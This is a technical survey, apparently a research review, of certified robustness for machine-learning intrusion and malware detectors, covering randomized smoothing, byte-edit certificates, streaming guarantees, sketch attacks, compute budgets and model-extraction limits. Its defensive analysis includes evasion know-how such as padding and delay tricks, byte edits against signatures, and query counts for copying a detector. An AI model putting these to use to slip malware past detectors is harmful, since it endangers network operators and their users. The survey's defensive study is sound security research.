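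The low initial certified accuracy on RT-IoT2022 came from too little noise in training rather than a failure of the method. Using four noisy copies of each training example instead of two raised certified accuracy from 4% to 76% for Llama 3 and from 10% to 69% for Qwen3. More copies do not always help, since the same change lowered Llama 3's certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%.

In another control, Li took the models trained with noise on every feature and added noise to the same number of randomly chosen features. Average certified accuracy was 72%, against 70% for the controlled features. Choosing the controlled features therefore did not improve accuracy, and the reason to prefer them is what the certificate means. All these figures are rough, because Li tested 40 inputs for most classes and trained each model once.

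Li also tested models on a collection they had not been trained on. The models never abstained, but only 33% of their answers were correct and certified, the same rate as guessing among three classes, so votes can be completely stable even when they are wrong.

### Derived features do not stay fixed

Li's certificate covers changes to directly controlled features only, so every other feature must stay exactly as it was. Real changes to traffic rarely leave the other features unchanged. Suppose malware that sends 10,000 bytes over two seconds adds 1,000 bytes of padding. The byte count, a directly controlled feature, rises by a tenth. The sender's data rate also rises by a tenth, which changes the rate of the whole flow, an indirectly controlled feature. The altered flow is therefore outside the certified set, even if the change to the byte count is well within the radius.

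Delays are a bigger problem because the list of controlled features for CIC-IDS-2018 includes no timing features, since those in the dataset combine both directions of the flow. An attacker who only adds pauses between packets changes nothing that the certificate covers. Li correctly argues that dependencies among controlled features do no harm, but this argument does not extend to features outside the group.

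One of Li's experiments suggests a fix. Li also added noise to the other features, with a σ of 0.05 instead of 0.25, and certified accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. Li still certified only the controlled features, but the formula for uneven noise would allow a broader certificate from the same votes. With 200 unanimous votes, it would permit changes of up to 0.05 × 1.825 = 0.09 in the other features if the controlled ones stayed the same, or smaller changes in both. This is a small allowance, but it would cover some real padding, which the original certificate does not.

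The baseline with noise on all features also avoids the problem. Its 99% on HIKARI-2021 is a stronger result than the 82% for controlled features because it holds for a wider set of changes at the same radius.

### Inserted packets and edited bytes

Another approach is to certify robustness to the attacker's actions instead of to changes in the features. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for packet padding, delays and dummy packets together. It applies these same actions to create the random copies of a flow, then certifies a region of combined changes that cannot alter the verdict. If a detector recalculates its features for every copy, the derived features change with the packets, so none of them has to be held fixed artificially.

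Yan and colleagues tested six models, from classifiers that use flow statistics to large networks that read raw bytes, on two traffic datasets. They report that their method gave much stronger guarantees against three published attacks than ordinary smoothing, BARS or a method designed for byte sequences, with very little loss on normal traffic. Of the traffic methods discussed here, theirs most closely matches what an evader does.

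*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) introduces a certification method for byte sequences and applies it to Windows malware. Adding numerical noise such as 0.07 to a byte makes no sense, so the method deletes bytes at random instead, each with probability d. The certified radius is measured in edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one byte.

The proof is easiest to follow for replaced bytes. Suppose the attacker replaces r bytes. With probability dʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains is identical to what would have remained of the original file. The attacker can influence only the other copies, so the winner's share falls by at most 1 − dʳ. The verdict is safe as long as

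p − (1 − dʳ) ≥ 1/2.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove the same bound for insertions and deletions using the longest sequence of bytes the two files share. Deletion alone is therefore enough to protect against all three kinds of edit.

The deletion rates have to be very high. At d = 99.5%, each copy of a 250-kilobyte file keeps only about 1,250 bytes. Even so, the vote was right for 96.5% of files in one collection, compared with 98.9% for the same kind of model without smoothing. The median radius was 137 edits, just below the formula's maximum of 138 at this rate. At d = 99.9%, the median radius rose to 688 edits, but accuracy fell to 83.7%. On a second collection, from the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, accuracy had already dropped to 86.9% at d = 99%, with a median radius of 68 edits.

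The radius can also be made larger for malicious files, which matter more because attackers have little reason to make a harmless file look malicious. Huang, Marchant and colleagues did this by lowering the share of votes needed to call a file malicious, which raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 edits at the same accuracy.

### Choosing the noise separately for each input

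*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo et al., 2026) works with a file's features instead of its bytes. It uses EMBER, a standard set of 2,381 features of Windows programs, including statistics on text strings and imported functions. The method divides the features into groups of about 50. To make each noisy copy, it sets 20% of the groups to zero and adds noise to a tenth of the remaining features. The detector takes a vote over 50 copies and calculates the radius as σΦ⁻¹(p).

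That formula assumes noise on every feature in every copy, and it can overstate the radius otherwise. Suppose a model calls a file malicious whenever one particular feature is below 0.5, and the feature's value is 0.499. The value becomes zero in 20% of copies, stays the same in 72% and receives noise in 8%, so about 96% of votes are "malicious". With 48 such votes out of 50 and σ = 0.3, the formula gives a radius of about 0.23. Yet if the feature rises by 0.002, the model classifies the unchanged 72% of copies as benign, and the verdict changes to benign.

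For each input, Giri and colleagues also search for the largest σ at which the lower bound on p still exceeds one half. They assume that this σ gives the largest radius, but it generally does not, because when p is barely above one half, Φ⁻¹(p) is close to zero, and so is the radius.

A more basic difficulty is that the proof requires the same noise distribution for both inputs. If the detector searches for σ again when the altered input arrives, it may choose a different value, and the certificate for the original input no longer applies. For example, a one-feature model might answer "malicious" between −0.6 and 0.6 and "benign" elsewhere. For an input at 0, it labels 95% of noisy copies malicious with σ = 0.3 but only 45% with σ = 1. The verdict therefore depends on σ, and an attacker may be able to influence which σ the search selects.

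Searching for a σ for each input also weakens the statistical guarantee. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and trying 20 values of σ on the same input can raise this to 2%. Designers can avoid both problems by choosing σ once, on separate data, and keeping it fixed. BARS mostly follows this approach, but it learns different noise for each traffic class, and the class of a live input is not known in advance. If the detector chose the noise based on the model's initial prediction, an attacker could change the noise by changing that prediction.

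The measured results of Giri and colleagues do not depend on the certificate, but they are less impressive than they look. A tool that rewrites a program's instructions without changing what it does hardly affected either model, and the ordinary model still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware and the smoothed one 99.86%. A large gap appeared only after the researchers also corrupted 40% of the feature groups at random, when the ordinary model caught 84% and the smoothed one 99.6%, but the smoothed model had trained on very similar corruption. Random corruption also does not test how either model handles an attacker who chooses changes deliberately.

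### What a radius means in bytes, packets and seconds

A radius is useful to an operator only in units that an attacker has to pay for. Suppose the example detector scales its features so that one unit means 1,000 bytes of average packet length or one second of average delay between packets. With σ = 0.25 and 200 unanimous votes, the radius of 0.456 then has these meanings:

- If the attacker changes only the packet length, the verdict is safe up to 456 bytes.
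- If the attacker changes only the delay, it is safe up to 456 milliseconds.
- If both change equally, the limits are 322 bytes and 322 milliseconds, because 0.456/√2 = 0.322.
- If 14 features change equally, each may change by only 0.122.

Malware that reports to its controller once an hour can easily wait an extra second between packets, so the certificate would stop only attackers who need to stay fast.

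Published radii are often hard to convert into the features' original units. Li describes the features both as scaled to a range from 0 to 1 and as scaled by their standard deviation. If they are scaled from 0 to 1, one packet or byte changes a count by at most 0.0001, so a radius of 0.05 covers a change of at least 500 packets or bytes in a single count. If they are scaled by their standard deviation, the same radius covers a twentieth of a standard deviation, which might be five bytes or five thousand, depending on the traffic. Giri and colleagues describe no rescaling. If their features keep their original units, one extra text string in a file changes the string count by 1, which is more than any radius that 50 votes can certify at σ = 0.3.

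The certificates for byte sequences need no conversion. The median certificate covers 137 edits, or about 0.06% of a file. Edits on this scale matter because many rules for recognizing malware depend on short byte patterns. Huang, Marchant and colleagues ran a widely used set of such rules and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes each, so an attacker could defeat most of them with fewer edits than the median certificate covers. But attackers can often append thousands of meaningless bytes to a program without breaking it, which is more than a certificate of this size covers.

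### Certificates and training against known attacks

The main alternative to certification is to generate attacks, train the model on them and test it again. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) combines standard attack methods with a logic solver that ensures real traffic could produce the altered features, so derived features change as they would on a network. Repeated training on these attacks made classifiers 52.7% more robust without lowering their accuracy, even against attackers with abilities beyond those assumed in training. The trained model still needs only one forward pass per verdict, whereas smoothing needs 200, which is why Li rules it out for real-time use.

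This kind of hardening comes with no guarantee. In the median case, PANTS was 70% more likely to find a successful attack than Amoeba and twice as likely as BAP (also called Blanket), two earlier methods. Yan and colleagues tested with both of these earlier methods and one other attack. A detector that has passed only those tests might do worse against PANTS. A valid certificate would hold against any of these attacks, as long as the changes stayed within its region.

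Attack tests and certificates can also give very different results for the same detector. Li attacked the smoothed models with inputs prepared on a substitute model. The attacks changed at most 8.6% of the verdicts that had been correct, while certified accuracy ranged from 59% to 82%. Part of this gap comes from inputs that the detector mislabelled before any attack, which lower certified accuracy but are not counted in the attack figure. Some of the correctly labelled inputs without a certificate are probably safe, but the proof method is too conservative to certify them. Others may be vulnerable to a stronger attack, since Li's did not take the voting into account.

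Training with noise also helps in practice, though unevenly. When Wang and colleagues retrained a detector with the simpler BARS noise, the success rate of a standard gradient attack on password-guessing traffic fell from 100% to 45%. The BAP attack still succeeded 85% of the time. The attacks could change each feature by up to 0.2, so a change to many features at once could far exceed the average certified radius of 0.13 for that class.

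Yan and colleagues add a second detector that looks for unusual traffic, to catch changes too large for the certificate to cover. Changes within the certified region cannot alter the verdict. Larger changes can, but they also make the flow look less like normal traffic. Yan and colleagues report that the combination worked consistently across attacks of different strengths. The second detector has no certificate, so an attacker who can make large changes that still look ordinary may get past both.

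## Keeping the certificate valid on a stream and within the deadline

A smoothing certificate covers a single input, but a detector that uses a sliding window classifies the same item several times. If the window holds the last ten flows, one altered flow appears in ten consecutive windows and may change ten verdicts. Each window can have a valid certificate, but the share of certified windows doesn't show how much damage one altered flow can do.

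At CERN, a neural network helps align crystals that steer stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. It classifies a sliding window of readings from two radiation monitors. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) looked for a single small disturbance that would mislead the network across a whole run of windows. On the one recording they tried, they found one that changed the classification in adjacent windows while the signal looked much the same.

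Their work also shows that preprocessing can make robustness results misleading. The software rescales each window by that window's own mean and standard deviation, so altering one reading changes every number in the network's input. A certificate for the rescaled numbers therefore does not directly translate into a guarantee about changes to the original signal. When Fink and colleagues attacked the rescaled numbers directly, the network seemed to withstand the attack on only 9.5% of inputs. After they checked each apparently successful attack against the real pipeline, the figure rose to 76.7%. Tools that prove robustness have trouble with this kind of rescaling, so Fink and colleagues tested the network only with attacks and did not certify its robustness.

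Longer windows are also harder to certify. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) certifies an anomaly detector using dynamic time warping, a distance that lets one sequence stretch or shrink in time to match another. With sequences of 10 readings, 91% to 94% of inputs received a certificate, depending on how much stretching the distance allowed. With 50 readings, the range was 71% to 83%.

Overlapping windows also make test results look more certain than they are. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) simulated windows that overlapped by 75%. Statistics that treated the windows as independent raised a false alarm 16.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% after a correction. On real recordings, overlap produced nearly four times as many windows but less than twice as much information. Certified accuracy measured on overlapping windows should also be treated with caution.

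### A guarantee for the average over a stream

*Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) certifies the model's average performance over the whole stream. The attacker may alter every item before it reaches the model, as long as the average change per item is at most ε, so it can concentrate the changes on a few items. A stronger attacker may alter the same item differently in each window that contains it.

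The defence adds Gaussian noise to each item and runs the model once, without a vote. If a right verdict scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the attack lowers the expected average score by at most

w × ψ(ε), with ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1,

where w is the number of items in a window. ψ(ε) is the most that moving one item by ε can change the probability of any outcome under the noise. The proof has three steps:

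1. Altering several items in a window changes the chance of a right verdict by at most the sum of their ψ values.
2. Each item appears in at most w windows, so its ψ value counts at most w times.
3. ψ rises ever more slowly as changes grow, so for a given budget the bound is largest when the attacker spreads the changes evenly. The average change ε therefore covers every other way of spending it.

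The bound does not depend on the length of the stream, but it grows in proportion to the length of the window. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.05, ψ is 0.08. The loss is then limited to 16 percentage points for a window of two items and 80 for a window of ten. At 13 items the bound exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing. A ten-second window over all of the example detector's traffic would hold 100,000 flows, and an average change of about 0.000006 per flow would make the bound useless.

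Kumar and colleagues tested the method on spoken digits and on motion-sensor recordings of people walking, sitting or lying down. Their main experiments used windows of two items, where each item was a quarter of a second of sound or five seconds of movement. The simulated attacker used its budget only when enough remained to cause a mistake. Performance under attack always stayed above the certified level, as the theorem requires. Kumar and colleagues do not show that the bound is tight, so the true worst case may be milder than the bound implies.

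High average accuracy may not be enough, because an intruder may need only one wrong verdict. Suppose an attacker may change the example's flows by 0.001 on average, with w = 2. At 10,000 verdicts a second, the changes can total 10 each second, enough to change 20 flows by 0.5 each, which is more than a 200-vote certificate can cover. The theorem limits the drop in accuracy to 0.32 percentage points, or 32 wrong verdicts a second.

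The first step of the proof is more useful here because it applies to each verdict separately. If the attacker changes one flow by 0.1, the chance of catching it falls by at most 16 percentage points in each window, for example from 95% to 79%. This guarantee holds for a single attack and requires one forward pass. However, because the noise is new each time, an attacker who can retry has about even odds of getting through within three attempts in the worst case. The theorem also assumes that the attacker alters existing items, whereas a real sender can insert new ones.

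### Counts that an attacker can watch and steer

Certificates take a flow's features as given, but some features summarize traffic that would take too much memory to count exactly. For these features, a monitor can keep a sketch, a small randomized summary that gives approximate answers. Per-flow counters like those on O'Cuill and colleagues' network card are exact, so they avoid the problem described next.

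One common statistic is the second moment, the sum of the squares of each sender's packet count. It measures how concentrated the traffic is: a thousand packets from one sender give 1,000,000, while one packet from each of a thousand senders gives 1,000. The classic sketch assigns every sender a random sign, +1 or −1, and adds the sender's sign to a counter for each packet. The square of the counter equals the second moment on average, because the contributions from pairs of different senders cancel out. Practical versions combine many counters.

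The cancellation depends on the traffic being independent of the signs, but an attacker who sees the estimates can infer the signs. With a single counter at 5, a packet from a new address moves the estimate from 25 to either 36 or 16, depending on that address's sign. Once the attacker has sorted enough addresses by sign, sending equally from both groups leaves the counter unchanged while the true value rises.

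Attackers can see how a system acts on a sketch's estimates, even though they rarely see the estimates. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, describe an internet provider whose monitor reroutes or slows suspicious traffic. The attacker notices and spreads the traffic out, so the input depends on the sketch's earlier answers, a case that the standard proofs for sketches do not cover.

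Researchers define robustness to such attackers as a game. In each round, the attacker chooses the next update after seeing every earlier answer, and the algorithm updates its memory and gives a new estimate. The algorithm is adversarially robust if, with high probability, all its estimates stay within a stated percentage of the truth. Woodruff and Zhou survey several ways to achieve this when counts can only grow:

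- Sketch switching keeps several independent sketches and replaces the one in use whenever the answer has grown by a set factor. A figure that starts at one and ends at a billion doubles only 30 times, so a few dozen sketches suffice for a rough answer.
- A second method makes one sketch so reliable that it is unlikely to fail on any of the possible sequences of rounded answers.
- Differential privacy, applied to the sketch's random choices instead of to personal data, stops the answers from revealing the signs.

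Deletions are much harder to handle, and monitors need them whenever old flows expire from a window. The answer can then rise and fall any number of times, so the first two methods fail on long streams. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, April 2026) shows that a robust algorithm can estimate the second moment and find the heaviest senders without memory proportional to the number of possible senders, which many researchers had believed necessary.

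Their algorithm starts new sketches with fresh random signs partway through the stream. It first estimates the total second moment by adding those of the older and newer traffic, which works unless the same senders are prominent in both. It then checks the result against an older sketch. If the estimate is wrong, the algorithm uses what the error reveals about the older traffic to improve later estimates. Few corrections are necessary, so the older sketch's signs stay hidden.

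In November, *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduced the memory for the second moment to nearly the minimum that any algorithm needs, with or without an attacker. The proof was checked in the formal language Lean. For an error of 1%, the main factor in the memory falls from 100 million to 10,000. The memory also depends on logarithmic factors, which will determine whether such an algorithm fits into a switch with 15 megabytes of fast memory.

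A robust sketch guarantees that the error in the features stays within a bound, and smoothing guarantees the verdict on those features. To combine the two guarantees, a designer has to subtract the sketch's error bound from the certified radius twice, once for the original flow and once for the altered one. If the error in the scaled features is at most 0.05, a certified radius of 0.456 leaves 0.356 for the attacker's changes.

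### What 220 forward passes cost

Even a certificate that is valid on the stream helps only if it arrives on time. On the example detector, Li's 20 initial and 200 certifying votes take:

- 220 × 20 µs = 4.4 ms per verdict on one core, out of the 5 ms allowed.
- 10,000 × 4.4 ms = 44 seconds of work every second, or 44 fully busy cores.

Exactly 44 cores would have no time to spare, but 55 bring the load down to 80%.

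Splitting each vote across the cores shortens the delay. All the noisy copies are available at once, so the cores don't have to wait for a batch to fill. If each of 55 cores runs four passes, the vote takes 80 microseconds, and the queueing formula gives an average wait of another 160 microseconds. The total of 0.24 milliseconds leaves most of the deadline free, although exchanging inputs and results between cores will add to the delay. The total work stays the same, so the number of cores needed does too.

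Taking fewer votes does reduce the work, but it also lowers the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify:

| Certifying votes, all unanimous | Passes, with 20 to pick the winner | Time on one core | Busy cores at 10,000 verdicts a second | Largest radius, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 29 | 0.58 ms | 5.8 | None |
| 20 | 40 | 0.8 ms | 8 | 0.137 |
| 50 | 70 | 1.4 ms | 14 | 0.283 |
| 100 | 120 | 2.4 ms | 24 | 0.375 |
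| 200 | 220 | 4.4 ms | 44 | 0.456 |
| 1,000 | 1,020 | 20.4 ms | 204 | 0.616 |

Going from 200 votes to 50 cuts the work by 68% and the radius by 38%. On the scale used earlier, protection for the average packet length shrinks from 456 bytes to 283. In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) report that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by only about 20%. However, image researchers often start from 100,000 samples, and a detector that can take only a few hundred is already in the range where further cuts shrink the radius quickly.

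### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Most flows do not need 200 votes if the operator only wants to know whether the radius reaches a fixed value. But checking an ordinary confidence bound after every vote would be a mistake, because each check adds another chance of a false certificate. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses confidence sequences, whose bounds hold at all checks together. In one version, the detector checks only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on votes and allots each check a share of the 0.1% error.

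If the example detector needs a radius of 0.1, the winner's share must be above Φ(0.1/0.25) = 65.5%. When all votes agree, the check after 32 votes succeeds. Including the 20 initial votes, such a case takes 52 passes, or about 1 millisecond. In Voráček's image tests, the best method needed an average of 531 votes for a radius of 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method.

Early stopping saves nothing when an attacker sends flows close to the decision boundary, because they need the full vote. On a 16-core system, 10,000 clear cases a second would occupy 10.4 cores, and about 1,300 borderline flows a second would fill the rest. Operators need a cap on votes and a rule for flows that reach it. The varying delay also leaks information about the model. Early stopping is a good way to reduce average computation, but the operator should still size the hardware for the worst case.

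### Certifying offline and voting online

A detector can also take a small vote on live traffic and run the slower certification later. This suits known malware particularly well. An operator could certify a library of recorded malicious flows with 10,000 votes each, for radii of up to 0.80. Certifying 100,000 recordings would take about five and a half hours on one core.

Live flows then get 20 votes, which take 0.4 milliseconds and occupy four cores in total. The detector passes a flow only if at least 18 votes are benign. For any variant within the certified radius of a recorded flow, each vote is more likely to be malicious than benign, so the chance of 18 or more benign votes is at most 1 in 5,000, leaving aside the small chance that the offline certificate is wrong. For a variant halfway to the edge of a 0.80 radius, the chance of that many benign votes is negligible.

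This rule also holds back some legitimate traffic. If 95% of the noisy copies of a harmless flow look benign, the detector will still hold the flow back 7.5% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover malware unlike anything in the library.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a surrogate network on vote counts collected in advance to predict the result of a large vote from a single pass. It subtracts a safety margin, set on separate data, from the prediction and converts what remains into a radius. On images, certified accuracy came within 0.84 percentage points of the accuracy from sampling. After about 100,000 queries, which the example detector receives in ten seconds, the method had saved as much computation as its training used.

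The security weakness is that the surrogate itself answers live queries. Its safety margin holds for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data, and an attacker's altered flow does not come from that distribution. The certificate shows that the full vote would not change, but the surrogate might no longer agree with that vote.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, deal with altered inputs explicitly. They use a quick test, such as whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and set the threshold so that on average at most 5% of inputs are both successfully altered and approved. On a large image collection, at a radius of 0.14, the test approved 56% of inputs using 51 passes, 50 of them to choose the label. Ordinary smoothing certified 70% using 2,000 passes. When the detector also ran the full certificate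 on inputs that the quick test rejected, the two together approved 72% using an average of 829 passes per input.

The 5% is an average over all traffic, and Zargarbashi and colleagues say that it does not hold for any particular class. If 1% of flows are malicious, all of them could be falsely approved without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also requires the original inputs to resemble the calibration data, but attackers choose which malware to start from. A low-compute test of this kind makes more sense for spotting unreliable verdicts than for keeping out a determined intruder.

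*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on the model's output probabilities, which cuts the computation per input almost tenfold. The baseline uses tens of thousands of passes, so a tenth of that computation is still far more than the 250 passes that fit within the example's deadline.

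### Certificates without sampling

Some models are simple enough that the vote can be calculated exactly. A decision stump checks one feature against a threshold, such as whether the longest packet exceeds 800 bytes, and adds a score that depends on the result. If the longest packet is 700 bytes and the noise has a standard deviation of 100 bytes, the noisy value stays below the threshold with probability Φ(1), or 84%.

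Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, group a model's stumps by feature. The noise on each feature is independent, so a program can add one feature at a time and track the probability of every possible total score. If three stumps on different features vote "malicious" with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70%, at least two do so with probability 90.2%, which gives R = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.902) = 0.32. The calculation needs no confidence bound, so the radius isn't capped by the number of sampled votes, and the detector never has to abstain for lack of them.

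The method also handles categorical features, such as protocol codes and flags, without adding noise to them. It calculates the worst effect of changing up to a chosen number of them and shifts the scores accordingly. One certificate can then cover, for example, both two changed flags and a small change in packet lengths.

| Data | Radius | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, robust training | Certified accuracy | Certified accuracy, earlier method |
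|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 0.7 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 82.5% | 60.6% |
| Diabetes records | 0.05 | 74.7% | 79.9% | 71.4% | Not reported |
| Images of shoes | 0.4 | 95.0% | 91.0% | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Handwritten 1 or 5 | 0.8 | 99.1% | 99.2% | 96.3% | 63.4% |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.8 | 96.0% | 96.3% | 89.6% | 23.0% |

*Results of Horváth and colleagues for their boosted stump ensembles.*

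Certifying about 2,000 images with more than 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds, or 0.6 milliseconds each. If one core of the example's machine were as fast, six cores would be enough. The shortcut depends on each stump reading only one feature. Full decision trees, like those in Isidoro Román's random forests, combine several features along each branch, so the features' contributions are harder to separate.

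Neural networks can avoid sampling if their design limits how fast the output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if a change of size r in the input changes the output by at most L × r. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, gives the resulting radius as

R = M / (√2 × L),

where M is the gap between the two highest scores. With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.57. The detector obtains it from the same forward pass as the verdict, so certification adds almost no time.

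Limiting how sharply a network can react lowers its accuracy, because the network finds it harder to separate similar classes. In the comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, one such one-pass network, built by Hu and colleagues in 2023, reached a certified accuracy of 35.0% on the large image collection, against 56.1% for smoothing. The two use different architectures, so the method may account for only part of the gap. The gap could well be smaller for a detector with two classes and a few dozen features, which has an easier task than a network that sorts images into a thousand categories.

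For the example detector, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Passes per verdict | Time on one core | Busy cores | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vote | 220 | 4.4 ms | 44 | Each certified flow, up to 0.456 |
| Early stopping at a radius of 0.1 | 52 to 220 | 1.04 to 4.4 ms | 10.4 to 44 | Each certified flow, up to 0.1 |
| Calibrated cheap test | 51 | 1.02 ms | 10.2 | The average over similar traffic |
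| Small vote, offline certificates | 20 | 0.4 ms | 4 | Variants of recorded flows, up to 0.80 |
| Stump ensemble | Exact calculation | About 0.6 ms | About 6 | Each certified flow |
| Lipschitz network | 1 | 0.02 ms | 0.2 | Each certified flow |
| One noisy pass | 1 | 0.02 ms | 0.2 | The average over the stream |

*Calculated for the example detector, assuming that a Lipschitz network runs as fast as the original model.*

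A stump ensemble is probably the best to try first. It suits flow features, covers flags and gives every flow its own guarantee with a seventh of the computation of a full vote. The results above come from medical records and images, though, so its accuracy on network traffic needs testing.

### When retraining voids a certificate

How much an operator has to redo after retraining depends on when the detector computes its certificates. A detector that votes on each live flow always uses the current model, so its new certificates are valid immediately. The operator has to replace radii for recorded flows, calibrated thresholds and surrogates, because they all describe the old model. For a Lipschitz network, the operator has to compute a new value of L.

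Retraining can also change how many bytes a given radius covers. If the new training data has longer packets and one unit now stands for 1,500 bytes instead of 1,000, a radius of 0.456 covers 684 bytes instead of 456. If one unit stood for 500 bytes, the same radius would cover only 228.

Voráček mentions a method by Ugare and colleagues that transfers certificates from one network to another, so some of the work of certifying the old model may be reusable. The basic idea is that if the winner's share of the votes is at least p under the old model, and the two models disagree on at most a share d of an input's noisy copies, the winner's share under the new model is at least p − d. With p = 0.966 and d = 0.02, the radius falls from 0.456 to 0.402. But showing with 99.9% confidence that d is this small takes at least 342 comparisons, more than the 200 votes needed for a new certificate. Reuse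 therefore saves work only for certificates that took thousands of votes, such as those in an offline library.

New certificates do not correct the effects of poisoned training data, so operators need to test the retrained model's accuracy on known attacks before relying on the certificates.

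## Limiting how much of the model an attacker can copy from its answers

A certificate against evasion does not stop an attacker from copying the detector, and reporting the certified radius can help them do it. For a smoothed detector, the radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the winning label's share of the votes, so anyone who knows σ can calculate p from R. The attacker then has an indication of how far the input lies from the decision boundary, as well as which side it is on.

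### Exact copies, close copies and copies good enough for evasion

An exact copy of a model gives the same verdict as the original on every possible input, usually because it has the same weights. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes parameter stealing, where the attacker tries to recover the weights, from functionality stealing, where the attacker only wants a model that gives similar answers.

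In practice, "similar" usually means agreement on typical inputs. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, measure it as

fidelity = (test inputs on which copy and original agree) / (all test inputs).

A copy can have high fidelity and still be useless. If 1% of traffic is malicious and the original is always right, a copy that labels all traffic benign has a fidelity of 99%. Oliynyk and colleagues also found, in attacks on three image classifiers, that copies reproduced the original's correct labels much better than its mistakes, which an evader looks for.

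To help an attacker evade the detector, a copy only has to be right near the malicious input being disguised. A change that makes the copy answer "benign" must usually have the same effect on the original. High fidelity does not ensure this, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Black Box* for antivirus software, where a verdict often depends on a few bytes of a file. They trained copies of 11 real antivirus products using only the products' yes-or-no verdicts. The copies matched 97.43% of the verdicts on average and also predicted which parts of a file mattered. Malware altered with that knowledge got past the products 84% of the time, and the copies were still nearly as accurate seven months later.

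The researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email protection could see its scores as well as its yes-or-no verdicts, because the product wrote the scores into the headers of the messages it processed. Anyone with a mailbox behind the filter could collect them. The public vulnerability record for the case, CVE-2019-20634, describes how an attacker could train a copycat classifier on the collected scores and use it to write malicious emails that would score better.

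### How many answers a copy needs

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. After q answers, an attacker has seen one of at most 2^q possible sequences, so a fixed method of copying can produce at most 2^q different copies. This limit holds however much computing power the attacker has.

Suppose the example detector has 10,000 weights of 32 bits each, and every setting of the weights gives a different set of verdicts. An attacker would then need at least 320,000 answers to be sure of an exact copy. The detector gives that many in 32 seconds, but a file-scanning service could ration its answers.

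A close copy can take far fewer queries than an exact one. Suppose a detector labels a flow malicious when a weighted sum of 100 features is above zero, and typical flows are spread evenly in all directions around zero. The decision boundary is flat, and if the copy's boundary is tilted from it by an angle θ, the two disagree on a share θ/180° of flows. A copy that disagrees on 1% of flows can therefore be tilted by 1.8 degrees.

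The number of answers needed lies between two limits:

- **At least 499.** A method that always gets within 1.8 degrees must be able to produce about 2^499 different copies, because there are so many directions in 100 dimensions.
- **At most 793.** The attacker can vary two features together and repeatedly halve the range of possible ratios between their weights. Nine answers determine the pair's direction to within 0.35 degrees. The attacker then treats each pair as one feature and combines it with another, which takes only seven answers because the signs are already known. All 99 steps take 50 × 9 + 49 × 7 = 793 answers. The errors add up to at most √7 × 0.35 = 0.93 degrees, or about 0.5% disagreement.

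If the detector returns the weighted sum, an attacker can find the exact weights from 100 well-chosen flows by solving 100 linear equations. Hiding the sum therefore multiplies the number of answers the attacker needs by less than eight in this example.

The attacker here can submit any combination of feature values. An attacker who can't choose the inputs and has to rely on ordinary traffic needs more answers, roughly in proportion to the number of features divided by the error, or 100/0.01 = 10,000. The example detector produces that many answers in one second.

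Neural networks have more complicated boundaries, and no equally simple count applies to them. Published attacks suggest that a small number of queries can still be enough. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) cites an attack that copied a handwritten-digit classifier with 100 queries, for less than a dollar. In the paper's own tests on text classifiers built from language models, an attacker needed only 5% as many queries as the original had training examples. All these counts are for attackers who see only the model's answers, but hardware leaks can reveal weights without any queries.

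### Why watching the queries cannot give a general proof

Many defences leave the answers alone and watch the queries instead, since a copier's inputs may look different from an ordinary customer's. Ari Karchmer studied whether such a defence can come with a proof in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). The defence should have two properties:

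- Completeness means that honest customers can use the model freely.
- Soundness means that the defence catches anyone who tries to copy the model and stops them before they succeed.

A defence with both properties could lead to a proof of security. If it accepts only customers whose queries look like random draws from ordinary inputs, a copier can learn only what random examples reveal. The copier then fails if no efficient algorithm can learn the model from such examples.

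The weak point is the phrase "look like", because queries can look random without being random. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) had already shown how to construct such queries. Its motivating example is a biologist who has to run experiments in a laboratory where everyone can watch. She wants to learn something from her experiments without letting onlookers learn more than they would from random ones.

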